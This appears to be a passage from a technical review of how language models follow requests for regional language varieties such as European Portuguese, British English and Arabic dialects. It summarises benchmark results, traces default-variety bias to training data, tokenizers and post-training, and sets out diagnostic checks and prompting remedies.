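A model with a middling score may mix Brazilian and European Portuguese in the same text, as linguists found among the weaker models. These models put pronouns before the verb, used gerunds and *você*, and wrote *geladeira* ("fridge", *frigorífico* in Portugal) and *ônibus*, sometimes alongside European vocabulary. Their spelling and accents were inconsistent too. Swapping a few words can't fix such a text, because the sentence structure is also Brazilian.

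Naming a variety can change what a model recommends as well as how it writes. When asked in European Portuguese mode what to use while the car is at the garage, Gemma-4-31B suggested checking the apps of Carris, STCP and Metro do Porto, which run public transport in Lisbon and Porto. Those apps help a user in Portugal but not a Portuguese speaker in Luxembourg. Conversely, a model could write perfect European Portuguese but recommend a service that exists only in Brazil. The P3B3 score is not designed to detect either problem.

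P3B3 covers everyday subjects, so a high score does not guarantee good control in legal or technical writing. It also does not test the Portuguese of Angola, Mozambique or Cape Verde.

### British English

For English, Nayeem and Rafiei tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows the percentage of answers that DiAlign labelled American. The formal questions are search queries, and the informal ones are from Reddit.

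| Model | Formal, "English" | Formal, British requested | Informal, "English" | Informal, British requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 | 45 | 77 | 35 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 76 | 42 | 73 | 38 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 76 | 51 | 75 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 42 | 73 | 40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 47 | 69 | 30 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 74 | 48 | 72 | 39 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69 | 46 | 68 | 38 |
| Falcon3-7B | 74 | 66 | 66 | 63 |
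| StableLM-2-1.6B | 74 | 70 | 73 | 67 |
| Velvet-2B | 73 | 69 | 71 | 68 |

The seven larger models clearly responded to the request. Their American share fell by 24 to 34 percentage points on formal questions and by 30 to 42 on informal ones. The three smallest models barely responded. StableLM-2's fall from 74% to 70% on formal questions could be chance, because the margin of error on a difference between two independent sets of 300 answers is about seven points. StableLM-2's developer is based in the United Kingdom, but this evidently did not improve the model's British English.

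GPT-4o's 45% is not the share of formal requests that it ignored, because DiAlign makes errors and has no neutral label. Nayeem and Rafiei did not collect answers to the same questions from British writers, so nobody knows what percentage a perfect model would score. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the percentages, because DiAlign scored both.

The larger models' answers also stayed more American on formal questions than on informal ones. The models may be worse at avoiding American English in encyclopedic prose. Or the search queries may concern American subjects more often, and DiAlign removes names but not every phrase associated with an American subject. A British writer explaining the US Senate would use many of the same phrases as an American.

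### Arabic dialects in 2024

The failures in Arabic were more severe. AL-QASIDA, published by Robinson and colleagues in December 2024, tested nine models on the dialects of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Palestine, Sudan, Egypt, Algeria and Morocco. Six of the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Cohere's Command-R and two models specialised in Arabic. The other three, which had not been trained to follow instructions, were the base versions of Llama and the two Command-R models.

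When the prompt named a dialect in English, GPT-4o was the only model with an average ADI2 score above 0.13, and it managed this for only half the dialects. ADI2 runs from 0 to 1, so 0.13 is very low. Llama 3.1, AceGPT (one of the Arabic specialists) and the base models could not do the task at all.

Scores were higher when users wrote in dialect and the model only had to continue in it, but almost all were still below 0.5. On this task, Llama 3.1 was among the best models and GPT-4o among the weaker ones. SILMA, an Arabic model that led a public ranking of such models at the time, came last. For the dialects that models handled worst, no model scored above 0.20 on either task, for any type of text.

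Most replies that weren't in the requested dialect were in Modern Standard Arabic. Two native speakers of Egyptian Arabic and one of Syrian Arabic rated replies from GPT-4o and Command-R+, and they found the same pattern as the automatic scores. The replies were fluent and otherwise did what the user asked, but most were not in the right dialect.

Robinson and colleagues also found that, with requests in English, the choice of dialect accounted for about 13% of the variation in scores, the choice of model for about 7%, and the position of the request within the prompt for 0.3%. Moving "answer in Egyptian Arabic" from the start of a prompt to the end was therefore unlikely to help. Worked examples in the prompt did help, and they require no training.

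These results explain why many Arabic speakers came to expect difficulty getting a model to write in their dialect. They are now dated, because every instruction-following model in the test has since had successors.

### Arabic dialects since GPT-5

Al Kautsar and colleagues tested a later generation, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a short conversation and had to add one reply, either in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) or in the dialect of one of 13 countries. GPT-5 rated the quality of the replies from 0 to 1, and GlotLID checked whether they matched the exact code for the requested variety:

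| Model | Quality, dialect requested | Exact match, dialect requested | Exact match, MSA requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.718 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.924 | 0.505 | 0.757 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.817 | 0.363 | 0.827 |
| Jais-2-8B | 0.730 | 0.208 | 0.789 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.604 | 0.164 | 0.780 |
| Hala-9B | 0.612 | 0.016 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.430 | 0.041 | 0.827 |

GPT-5's score of 0.454 probably understates how often it wrote in the requested dialect, because GlotLID gave it zero for four countries even where the replies were plausible. If every country counted equally, a model with zeros for those four could average at most 9/13, or 0.69, and GPT-5 would have averaged about 0.66 on the other nine. GlotLID also rejected more than a quarter of GPT-5's replies when the request was for MSA, which GPT-5 can certainly write. Some of those replies may have contained dialect, but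 GlotLID probably mislabelled many of them.

Specialising in Arabic evidently does not guarantee control over Arabic dialects. Hala-9B, a model built for Arabic, had the highest match rate when the prompt asked for MSA and the lowest when it asked for a dialect, because it wrote MSA almost regardless of the request. ALLaM-7B, another Arabic-centred model of similar size, matched the requested dialect 36% of the time.

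In November 2026, Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, tested translation from English into 15 dialects and MSA. They gave each model two instructions, one to translate into "Arabic" and one that named the country's dialect. This separates the default from the response to a request. For GPT-4.1-mini, naming the dialect had these effects on BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

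| Test set | "Arabic" requested | Dialect named |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 6.0 | 23.6 |
| Syrian | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| Saudi | 9.5 | 16.1 |
| Moroccan | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| Tunisian | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| MSA | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| Omani | 21.0 | 18.6 |

Requesting the dialect raised the score for every dialect except Omani, 14 of the 15. The human translations for Omani overlapped with GPT-4.1-mini's general "Arabic" output even more than the MSA translations did. They may have been close to MSA, in which case a more dialectal answer would score lower.

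A BLEU score of 23.6 looks poor, but human ratings of Egyptian translations give a very different impression. Jon and colleagues had 100 sentences from each of four models rated for accuracy and for dialect, both out of 100:

| Model | Accuracy | Egyptian dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Jais-2-70B | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Command-R (August 2024) | 93.4 | 86.8 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 93.0 | 36.4 |

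When a dialect has no standard spelling, a correct translation can still lose points on BLEU. The score is useful for comparing two instructions on the same sentences, but not for deciding whether a translation is good enough to use. A test of accuracy alone would miss EuroLLM-9B's dialect errors. Its translations conveyed the meaning nearly as well as the other models' did, but 59 of its 94 recorded errors were major dialect mismatches.

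These results are far better than those of 2024, but newer models are only part of the reason. Jon and colleagues used short everyday sentences such as "How much is the breakfast?", which people normally say in dialect. Writing several paragraphs of advice in Egyptian Arabic is harder. The test sentences have been public since 2018 and some models may have seen them in training, so the low scores are more trustworthy than the high ones.

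The same study shows that a model can default strongly to a dialect and still follow dialect requests poorly. Nile-Chat-12B wrote Egyptian or Sudanese Arabic whichever dialect the prompt requested. Its developers built it for the dialects of the Nile, so this is not a defect for its intended users. However, a tester who requested only Egyptian would wrongly conclude that the model was following the instruction.

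Models can also fail to follow a less direct cue, such as a prompt written in the dialect. In August 2025, Nacar (2025) ran 23 prompts five times each through HUMAIN Chat, a Saudi chat service, for *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*. A greeting in Egyptian Arabic often produced a formal self-introduction in MSA, and a Hijazi Arabic question about the news in Jeddah produced MSA bulletins. A Najdi Arabic question about the weather in Riyadh frequently produced a summary in English. Nacar suggests that the model switched language when it drew on outside information. If so, search-based answers would need to be tested separately.

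That study's scores are less convincing than its examples. Three language-model judges gave perfect marks for dialect in Najdi, Hijazi and Egyptian, although Nacar describes replies in MSA or English for the same three dialects. The judges may have scored whether the model understood the dialect, or whether its reply was good Arabic, rather than whether it replied in the dialect.

### Less prestigious dialects within a country

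A model's score for "Egyptian Arabic" usually measures how well it handles the speech of Cairo. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (September 2026) examined whether five models favour Cairene over Sa'idi, the dialect of Upper Egypt. The study took sentences from a Sa'idi collection and replaced Sa'idi features with Cairene ones, usually one at a time. It also made versions with nonsense forms in the same places, then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the original, Cairene and nonsense versions.

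Four of the five models gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80% of the time, even though the rest of the sentence was usually still Sa'idi. These included NileChat-4B, which had extra training on Egyptian Arabic. The fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, did so only about 50% of the time. When Cairene ranked first, the models preferred Sa'idi to nonsense in about 90% of cases, so they had evidently learned something about Sa'idi.

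The study did not test any model on writing Sa'idi, and a model can produce a less probable form when prompted for it. But the study gives good reason to expect that models will write Cairene when a request names only Egypt. A country-level classifier would count that answer as a success, even if the user wanted the dialect of Aswan.

### Spanish, German and Chinese varieties

Research on Spanish has focused on models' knowledge of its varieties. *It's the same but not the same* (2025) gave nine models multiple-choice questions about the grammar and vocabulary of seven varieties. All nine identified the Spanish of Spain best, and only GPT-4o could recognise the variation across the language. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models on the regional use of 934 vocabulary items. The paper presents this as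 a complement to tests of free writing. A model may correctly identify *colectivo* as the Argentine word for a bus and still write *autobús* when it answers an Argentine.

Tests of how well models write German dialects are small but discouraging. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), researchers asked models to write one sentence in Bavarian. GPT-4o-mini succeeded, using authentic features such as *gwunn* for Standard German *gewonnen* ("won"). Gemma-2 wrote what the researchers call "pseudo-Bavarian", and most other models wrote gibberish. The models date from 2024, and one sentence is not enough to show that a model could hold a conversation in Bavarian.

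*Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) uses a narrower test, in which models receive a definition in Standard German and must give the matching word in the dialect of Mainz. The models did badly. The scoring required an exact match with a dictionary, which is strict for a dialect that people spell in different ways, but the test does isolate vocabulary from grammar and style.

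Finding out whether a model knows a dialect requires testing it, not just asking it. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) reports that several models answered yes to the title question, South Tyrolean German for "Do you understand me?". But the large multilingual test suites that developers commonly use include neither South Tyrolean nor Bavarian, so a developer could release a model without measuring how well it writes either dialect.

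Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong use Cantonese in conversation but follow Mandarin grammar and vocabulary in formal writing, a split similar to Arabic diglossia. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested Gemma 2 and Mistral Large. Annotators found Cantonese mixed with similar languages in the replies to Cantonese prompts. The exercise was about safety, so this is evidence of how the models respond to the language of a prompt, not to an explicit request for Cantonese.

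Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state in *CantoneseLLM v2* that no open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) produces colloquial Cantonese. That may be too sweeping, since in their own example Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking worked through an arithmetic problem in Cantonese, using the traditional characters preferred in Hong Kong.

The smaller Qwen3-8B reached the same correct answer but reasoned in simplified characters, writing two Cantonese words, 隻 (used for counting eggs) and 只 ("only"), as the same character. This raises the question of whether a request for a variety should also apply to a model's visible reasoning, which the Portuguese and English tests don't address. The example also illustrates Cheng and colleagues' warning about multiple-choice tests, which give credit for the right answer whatever variety the model writes in.

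For Taiwanese Mandarin, *Characterizing Bias* (2025) compared 110 terms that differ between Taiwan and Mainland China. In the text collections it examined, Taiwanese terms dominated in traditional characters and Mainland terms in simplified ones. The comparison covers text that models could learn from and doesn't measure what they write. Testers should still check script and vocabulary separately, because a program can convert Mainland text to traditional characters without changing its vocabulary.

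### What separates success from failure

The biggest improvement in the Portuguese results came with a new model generation rather than a larger size. When prompted for European Portuguese, Qwen3-8B scored 32.7, while Qwen3.5-9B, its successor of nearly the same size, scored 86.1. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in training. Newer models do not always score higher, though. OLMo-3-7B came out months after Gemma-3-12B and scored 23.3 against Gemma's 92.9.

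Size helped in every family that P3B3 covers, but by less. The larger model scored 25 points higher for Apertus, about 20 for Llama and OLMo, 7 for Qwen3.5 and 4 for Gemma 4. The Llama and OLMo figures also include the effect of a slightly newer release. Gemma-4-E4B, one of the smallest models in the test, beat Llama-3.3-70B by almost 27 points, so a developer who needs a small model does not have to accept poor control. In the English results, the three models that barely responded were the three smallest. Their size or their training could equally be the cause, because each came from a different developer with no larger model in the test.

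Success also depends on the variety. Most models already write dominant standards such as Brazilian Portuguese and MSA by default. European Portuguese and British English require a change from that default, but both have plenty of published text and settled spelling. Among dialects, models have generally done better with Egyptian than with less documented ones such as Tunisian or Bavarian. Control over one variety does not transfer to another, so developers need to test each variety they serve. EuroLLM-22B follows requests for European Portuguese well, while the smaller EuroLLM-9B mostly wrote MSA when prompted for Egyptian.

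Conversation length matters most for models with weak control. In P3B3, these models drifted towards Brazilian Portuguese after a request for European Portuguese, as did Llama, despite a stronger start. Scores stayed stable when the prompt named no variety or requested Brazilian, so the drift was towards the default rather than a general loss of consistency. The averages in the Portuguese table combine all turns, so for a model that drifts, they understate how well it followed the request in its first answer and overstate how well it did in later ones.

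## Why models fall back on the dominant variety

If a model asked for European Portuguese writes *ônibus*, it may never have learned that people in Portugal say *autocarro*, or it may have learned this but still give *ônibus* a higher probability. The remedy depends on which is true, because the model needs to learn new words only in the first case.

Even a mild preference can produce uniform output. If a model gives *color* a probability of 75% and *colour* 25%, random sampling produces *colour* a quarter of the time, but greedy decoding never does.

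For British English, and to a lesser extent the larger Arabic dialects, the evidence points mainly to a preference for the dominant variety. Models also have gaps in their knowledge of Latin American Spanish and some national varieties of English.

### American English in the training data

Nayeem and Rafiei traced the preference for American English from the training data to the output. They started with six public text collections that developers use for pretraining. In each, they counted the 1,813 pairs of American and British forms on their list, and they ran DiAlign on a sample of 10,000 documents. The table gives the American share in percent:

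| Collection | Spelling pairs | Vocabulary pairs | DiAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (novels) | 86.8 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Wikipedia | 72.9 | 61.4 | 72.2 |
| C4 (web pages) | 75.1 | 67.0 | 73.7 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77.3 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| RedPajama (mixed, sample) | 76.0 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| Dolma (mixed, sample) | 77.3 | 67.8 | 75.1 |

American forms are more common in every collection, but British forms are far from rare. C4 has 156 billion tokens, and about a quarter of its spellings are British where the two varieties differ, so *colour* appears in it very often. An American default is therefore unlikely to come from a failure to learn British spelling. It is less certain that models have learned British grammar and idiom, because Australian, Indian and Nigerian writers also use most of these spellings, and the collections therefore contain less text from Britain than the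 table suggests.

The counts ignore context, which distorts some pairs. British writers use *program* for software, and every such use counts as American. *Lift* and *torch* have other meanings in American English, and those uses count as British. This may partly explain why vocabulary looks more balanced than spelling.

Post-training data is at least as American. Nayeem and Rafiei found 28.9 million occurrences of words on their list across 21 public datasets, and 76.17% were American. The share was 80.94% in the datasets for preference tuning, reward models and safety training. Among individual datasets, it ranged from 65.29% in Databricks Dolly 15k, which people wrote, to 89.72% in WizardLM Evol-Instruct v2, which a language model generated. If that difference is typical, training on synthetic data passes one model's default to American English on to the next.

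Those overall shares give frequent words more weight, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. An average over word pairs is closer to the table's measure. By that average, the post-training datasets were 88.55% American in spelling and 76.22% in vocabulary, higher than any of the six pretraining collections. The audit covers only public data, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish theirs.

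### Tokenizers

A tokenizer splits text into the tokens that a model reads and writes. Developers build its vocabulary from strings that are frequent in a sample of text, so a common word tends to be one token and a rare word several. Nayeem and Rafiei ran their word pairs through nine tokenizers and found that British forms usually needed more tokens. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, British spellings took 2.77 tokens on average and American ones 2.65. Where the two varieties use different words, the averages were 2.57 and 2.21. Some of this gap reflects length, since *colour*, *travelled* and *programme* have more letters than their American counterparts.

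The tokenizer gaps do not match how well the models responded to requests for British English. Only Velvet-2B's tokenizer split British spellings into fewer pieces than American ones, though the difference was too small to be significant, and the model barely responded to such requests. Gemma-3-27B's tokenizer had the largest spelling gap, 5.4%, but the model responded about as well as other large ones. StableLM-2 comes from a British developer, but its tokenizer is derived from an American one and splits every word on both lists exactly as GPT-4's does.

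In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested the tokenizer's role more directly, using reasoning problems in standard and African American English. Models were less accurate on the dialect versions. Yang fed the problems to nine models one character at a time. If the splitting of words had caused the accuracy gap, this should have narrowed it. The gap narrowed in four models and widened in five, with no significant change overall.

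That experiment tested understanding dialect, not writing it. It also changed the tokenizer only after training, so it cannot rule out an effect during training. Still, neither study gives developers much reason to expect a new tokenizer to fix an unwanted default.

### Prediction cost before and after post-training

Prediction cost measures how improbable a model finds a text. It is the negative logarithm of the text's probability, divided by the number of tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei put American and British spellings into otherwise identical sentences, such as "The word is colour", and kept only the pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens. They tested five model families, each in a base version, which has had only pretraining, and a post-trained version. The table shows the extra cost per token of the British sentence:

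| Model family | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.303 | 0.420 |

These numbers look small because they are averages per token. For a sentence of six tokens, a gap of 0.189 makes the American version about 3.1 times as probable as the British one (*e*^(6 × 0.189)). After post-training, Llama's ratio is about 4.9, and StableLM's rises from 3.5 to 11. The spelling counts in C4 would also predict a ratio of three to one, so the base models may be reproducing the frequencies in their data. The match is only suggestive, since six tokens is an assumed length.

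The gap was larger after post-training in all five families, but this correlation across released checkpoints doesn't establish the cause. The developers used different data and methods, and nobody retrained the same model with a different share of American text. Post-training also tends to make a model's probabilities more extreme, which would widen the gap between any common form and its rarer alternative. Running the same test on synonym pairs unrelated to region would show how much of the increase is specific to American English.

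All ten checkpoints also assigned a lower probability to the British sentence in every pair. That is surprisingly uniform across more than a thousand pairs per model, and the sentences are artificial, so the result needs repeating with natural text.

### Following the preference through post-training

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, came closer to finding the stage responsible. They followed ten families of open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The models answered 287 requests, each written in standard American English and again in other forms, including British spelling, African American English and informal standard English. Kou and colleagues then computed a convergence ratio, which for British spelling is

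(British forms in replies to the British version − British forms in replies to the American version) / (British forms in the British version − British forms in the American version)

with each quantity measured as a rate. A ratio of 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means that the user's spelling makes no difference. Phrases of four or more words copied from the request did not count.

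For OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for British spelling fell at two stages:

| Stage | Convergence ratio |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.171 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.120 |
| After direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 0.058 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.060 |

DPO lowered the ratio for British spelling in nine of the ten families and for informal English in all ten. The prompt format was the same before and after DPO, so a change of format can't explain the drop.

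The models could still produce dialect features after post-training. In its ordinary replies, OLMo-2-7B used features of African American English at about 1% of their rate in authentic text, but this rose to 57% when the prompt asked for a reply in the user's variety. These rates measure how often the features appear, not whether a speaker would find the replies natural.

The ranking among varieties also predates post-training. In the base version of OLMo-2-7B, convergence rose with the social prestige of the variety (a rank correlation of 0.78). After DPO the correlation was 0.85, though convergence was much lower overall.

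Kou and colleagues also tested whether DPO itself affects varieties differently. They took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and measured how DPO changed the probability of each. After they adjusted for the replies' original probability and length, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American or Singapore English in all ten families. The difference averaged 0.020 in log probability per token, or about 2%.

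That finding is less certain than the general fall in convergence. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing some of the data, and their preregistered analysis gave a clear result in only two of the ten families. There is good evidence, though, that post-training makes replies more standard for nearly everyone.

In a small causal test, they also repeated DPO on OLMo-2-1B with added pairs in which the preferred reply was in dialect. The model began to match its users' dialect more, but only when these pairs made up a third of the data. Preference data can therefore change the default, but the few dialect examples in ordinary datasets are unlikely to.

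### Base and post-trained models in Arabic

The Arabic evidence is older and harder to interpret. Robinson and colleagues suspected that post-training makes models reluctant to write dialect, because the human-written examples it uses are mostly in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and newly collected examples tend to sound official. They compared three base models with their post-trained versions. When the user wrote in dialect, the base versions of Command-R and Command-R+ stayed in dialect better than the post-trained versions.

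Base models tend to repeat the prompt, which seriously confounds the comparison. If the prompt is in Egyptian Arabic, repeating it counts as good Egyptian. Deleting copies before scoring reduces the problem, but a slightly altered copy could survive. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that repetition partly explains why human raters gave base Command-R+ better marks for dialect. The same raters found its text less fluent and its answers less responsive.

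Repetition aside, a base model is built to continue a text in the style in which it began. If it continues an Egyptian Arabic prompt in the same dialect, it has learned something of the dialect, but it may not use it when answering a question. The base models could not carry out requests made in English at all, so post-training gave them that ability as well as a bias toward the dominant variety.

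Llama 3.1 weakens the case further, because its post-trained version kept to the user's dialect about as well as its base version did. Whatever post-training did to the Command models is therefore not inevitable. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt also raised Command-R+'s dialect scores, which suggests that the model still had much of the ability.

### Reward models

Many forms of preference tuning score answers with a reward model, a separate model trained on people's choices between answers. Any bias in its scores can pass to the model being tuned.

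*Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested reward models on prompts in African American English. Each prompt came with two completions, one in the same dialect and one in mainstream American English. The reward models generally scored the mainstream completion higher, even though it did not match the prompt's dialect. When the prompt was in mainstream English, they scored the matching completion higher. A model trained on such scores would learn to answer everyone in mainstream English.

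Yang found a less consistent pattern. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated words found only in African American English than to words found only in standard English. In complete reasoning problems, the penalty for dialect varied with the task and the reward model. A developer therefore can't assume whether a particular reward model has the bias, but can test for it before training by scoring a few hundred matched pairs of answers in the target variety and the dominant one.

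### Does Arabic dialect pass through MSA inside the model?

One possible explanation for the Arabic default is that models convert dialect into MSA internally and then work in MSA. Sallouh, Popovič and Färber tested this in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (October 2026), using the same travel sentences in 25 city dialects and MSA. They recorded the models' hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token) and estimated which variety each one most resembled.

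If MSA were an internal hub, tokens from the dialects would resemble it more than their own dialect, and its share of the probability would be well above an equal share, which is 3.8% with 26 varieties. Every variety's share stayed close to 3.8% in all layers. In about 30% of comparisons, a token resembled a competing variety more than its own, but these matches were not concentrated in any one variety. The same method found a clear peak in the middle layers for separate languages, so it can detect a strong effect of this kind.

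The result is evidence that the model doesn't pass through MSA internally before producing dialect, but it doesn't rule out a preference for MSA that arises later, when the model chooses its words. Sallouh and colleagues list several possible sources they did not test: the amount of MSA in the training data, preference tuning, and the dialects' lack of standard spelling.

Variation in spelling could lead a model to write MSA even when the dialect word is more probable. Suppose a model gives a dialect word a total probability of 60%, divided equally among three spellings, and gives the MSA word the remaining 40%. Each dialect spelling has only 20%, so greedy decoding produces the MSA word.

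The study examined only how models process short sentences, not how they generate text. Most of the detailed analysis used BLOOM and mGPT, two older models that had not been trained as assistants, so it provides little evidence about the effects of post-training. The study tested the three newer models, including the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, on only 100 sentences per variety.

The dialects' hidden states overlapped heavily with one another, which may matter even without a dominant variety. Sallouh and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Elshabrawy and others in which separating dialects from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) in the hidden states during fine-tuning improved dialect output.

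### What models do not know

*DialectLLM-Bench*, on which Oh and colleagues tested models' ability to name varieties of English, shows where knowledge may be missing. A second task was to choose the reply that suited a conversation, and the best models again averaged about 70%. None of the 17 reached 40% on naming Canadian English, which the larger models often took for American:

| Model | Canadian identified correctly | Canadian labelled American |
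|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15% | 69% |

Some short conversations are valid in several varieties, and the benchmark accepts any of them, which raises the score a model can get by guessing. Answering "British" every time would score 37% on conversations with one exchange and 26% on those with eight. On the conversations with the most dialect grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters did worse than it would have by always answering "British".

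A model that fails to name a variety may still be able to write it, since a request supplies the name. The mistakes that models made while Oh and colleagues were building the dataset are better evidence that models have trouble writing some varieties. When asked to convert American text into Australian English, a model changed *eggplant* to *aubergine*, although Australians say *eggplant*. For Canadian English, models changed *organize* to *organise*, although Canadians generally keep the *z*. They also used British spellings for Philippine English, which follows American spelling.

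In each of these errors, the model replaced a correct American form, so a preference for American English cannot explain them. The model was following the request, but it had not learned the variety and used British English in its place. More insistent prompting would probably make such errors worse.

The same project had a different problem with grammar. Even strong models kept falling back on American grammar despite prompts to the contrary, so the researchers had them apply one written rule at a time. A model does not need to have learned a rule beforehand if the prompt supplies it. Its failure to apply several rules at once therefore comes more from a bias toward American grammar, or from difficulty with long instructions, than from missing knowledge.

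### Spanish vocabulary

Tests of Spanish show large gaps, but it is hard to tell whether these reflect what models know or what they prefer. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* tested ten models on which words people in each country mainly use. For example, the main word for a car in Spain is *coche*, while Argentina uses *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*. GPT-4o had the highest average score on multiple-choice questions, at 0.346 out of 1. Nine of the ten models scored highest on Spain.

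All ten models scored lowest on Chile, between 0.125 and 0.152. A baseline that always picks the first few options scored 0.137 across all countries, so the models' knowledge of Chilean vocabulary barely helped them on this task. The models tended to score worse on countries whose vocabulary is further from Spain's.

The results depended heavily on the form of the question. In the same study, when asked whether people in a country use a given word, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes for only 1.5% of the words they do use. Its yes answers were correct 86% of the time, and it beat the baseline on multiple-choice questions. A tester who used only yes-or-no questions would have mistaken its bias against answering yes for a lack of knowledge.

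*Es igual pero no es lo mismo* (Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues, 2025), cited earlier by its English title, tested nine models on 30 grammar and vocabulary questions. GPT-4o answered 29 correctly for Spain but only 21 for Mexico and Central America, although Mexican Spanish has the most speakers. For the Caribbean mainland, models chose *frijoles* or *alubias* for beans instead of *caraotas*. Mistral-7B got all ten vocabulary questions wrong for Andean Spanish.

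These errors may reflect ignorance of the regional words, but the scoring can't rule out a preference for the dominant ones. The prompt told the model to answer as a native of the region, and the researchers took the option with the highest probability as its answer. A model that had learned *caraotas* as a Venezuelan word but still gave *frijoles* a slightly higher probability would fail the question. The study of Sa'idi and Cairene Arabic avoided this problem by including nonsense forms. Most models ranked Sa'idi below Cairene but above nonsense, as would be expected if they had some knowledge of Sa'idi but preferred Cairene.

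### How small error rates add up

A model can know a variety well and still leak in most of its longer texts. Suppose a text contains *n* places where the writer must choose between markers of two varieties, and the model chooses correctly with probability *p* each time. If the choices are independent, the probability that the whole text is free of leakage is *p*ⁿ. For 20 choices:

| Correct at each choice | Texts with no leakage |
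|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% |
| 99% | 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% |
| 99.5% | 0.995²⁰ ≈ 90% |

A long report could easily contain 100 choices between varieties. If a model makes each choice with 99% accuracy, only 37% of such reports will be without an error. This is why a user may complain of constant leakage from a model that scores well on a test of single words.

The independence assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. Each Brazilian construction a model writes makes the context for its next choice a little more Brazilian, so another error becomes more likely and errors cluster in fewer texts. In the extreme case, a model with 95% accuracy would make all its errors in 5% of its texts and leave the other 95% clean. Counting the share of clean texts directly is safer than calculating it from accuracy at each choice.

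Comparing random sampling with greedy decoding can help identify the cause of leakage. If a model gives the correct word a probability of 95%, random sampling will produce a wrong word about one time in 20, while greedy decoding will always produce the correct one. Leakage that disappears with greedy decoding therefore occurs where the model already ranks the correct word first. If greedy decoding also produces the wrong word, the model ranks that word first, and the tester still has to find out why.

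### Telling the two causes apart

The diagnosis works best word by word, or construction by construction, because one model can have both problems. A tester can collect the 50 or so most frequent errors from outputs where the prompt named the variety, then put each through these checks:

| Check | Result that suggests preference | Result that suggests missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the local form directly, in several phrasings | The model gives the right form | It gives a wrong form or one from a third variety |
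| Put native text in the prompt that doesn't contain the form, then repeat the original request | The right form appears | The error remains |
| With open weights, compare the probabilities of the right, dominant and nonsense forms in a native sentence | Dominant form first, right form well above nonsense | Right form no more probable than nonsense |

For the *autocarro* example, the tester would ask what people in Portugal call a bus, then give the model a few paragraphs of European Portuguese on another subject and repeat the question about transport. If the model gives the right word when asked and uses it after reading the paragraphs, it does not need to learn the word.

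Direct questions work better for vocabulary than for grammar, since a model may describe a rule correctly and still not apply it. For grammar, the check with native text is more informative, as long as the tester ignores anything copied from the prompt. If most errors seem to come from a preference for the dominant variety, prompting is the easiest thing to try next. If most seem to come from missing knowledge, the model needs to be given the forms, either as a glossary in the prompt or through further training.

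## Remedies that need no training

Rewording a request takes almost no effort or extra computation, so it is the natural first step. Adding examples makes every prompt longer, and rewriting a draft or choosing among several multiplies the computing time. Steering a model's internal activations adds little computation when the model runs, but setting it up requires open weights, parallel text and experimentation.

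Switching to another model also requires no training and may help more than any of these remedies, as the gap between Qwen3-8B and its successor showed for European Portuguese.

### Wording the request

The best-supported advice is to name the variety, even when the user already writes in it. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) tested two Arabic-centred models, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, on dialect prompts, first alone and then with an English system prompt. The system prompt instructed the model to answer entirely in the named dialect, use natural colloquial language instead of Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), and not switch dialects. For Egyptian, this raised ALLaM's ADI2 score from 0.31 to 0.63 and Fanar's from 0.02 to 0.38. Scores rose for all four dialects in both models, though Fanar's Saudi score reached only 0.03.

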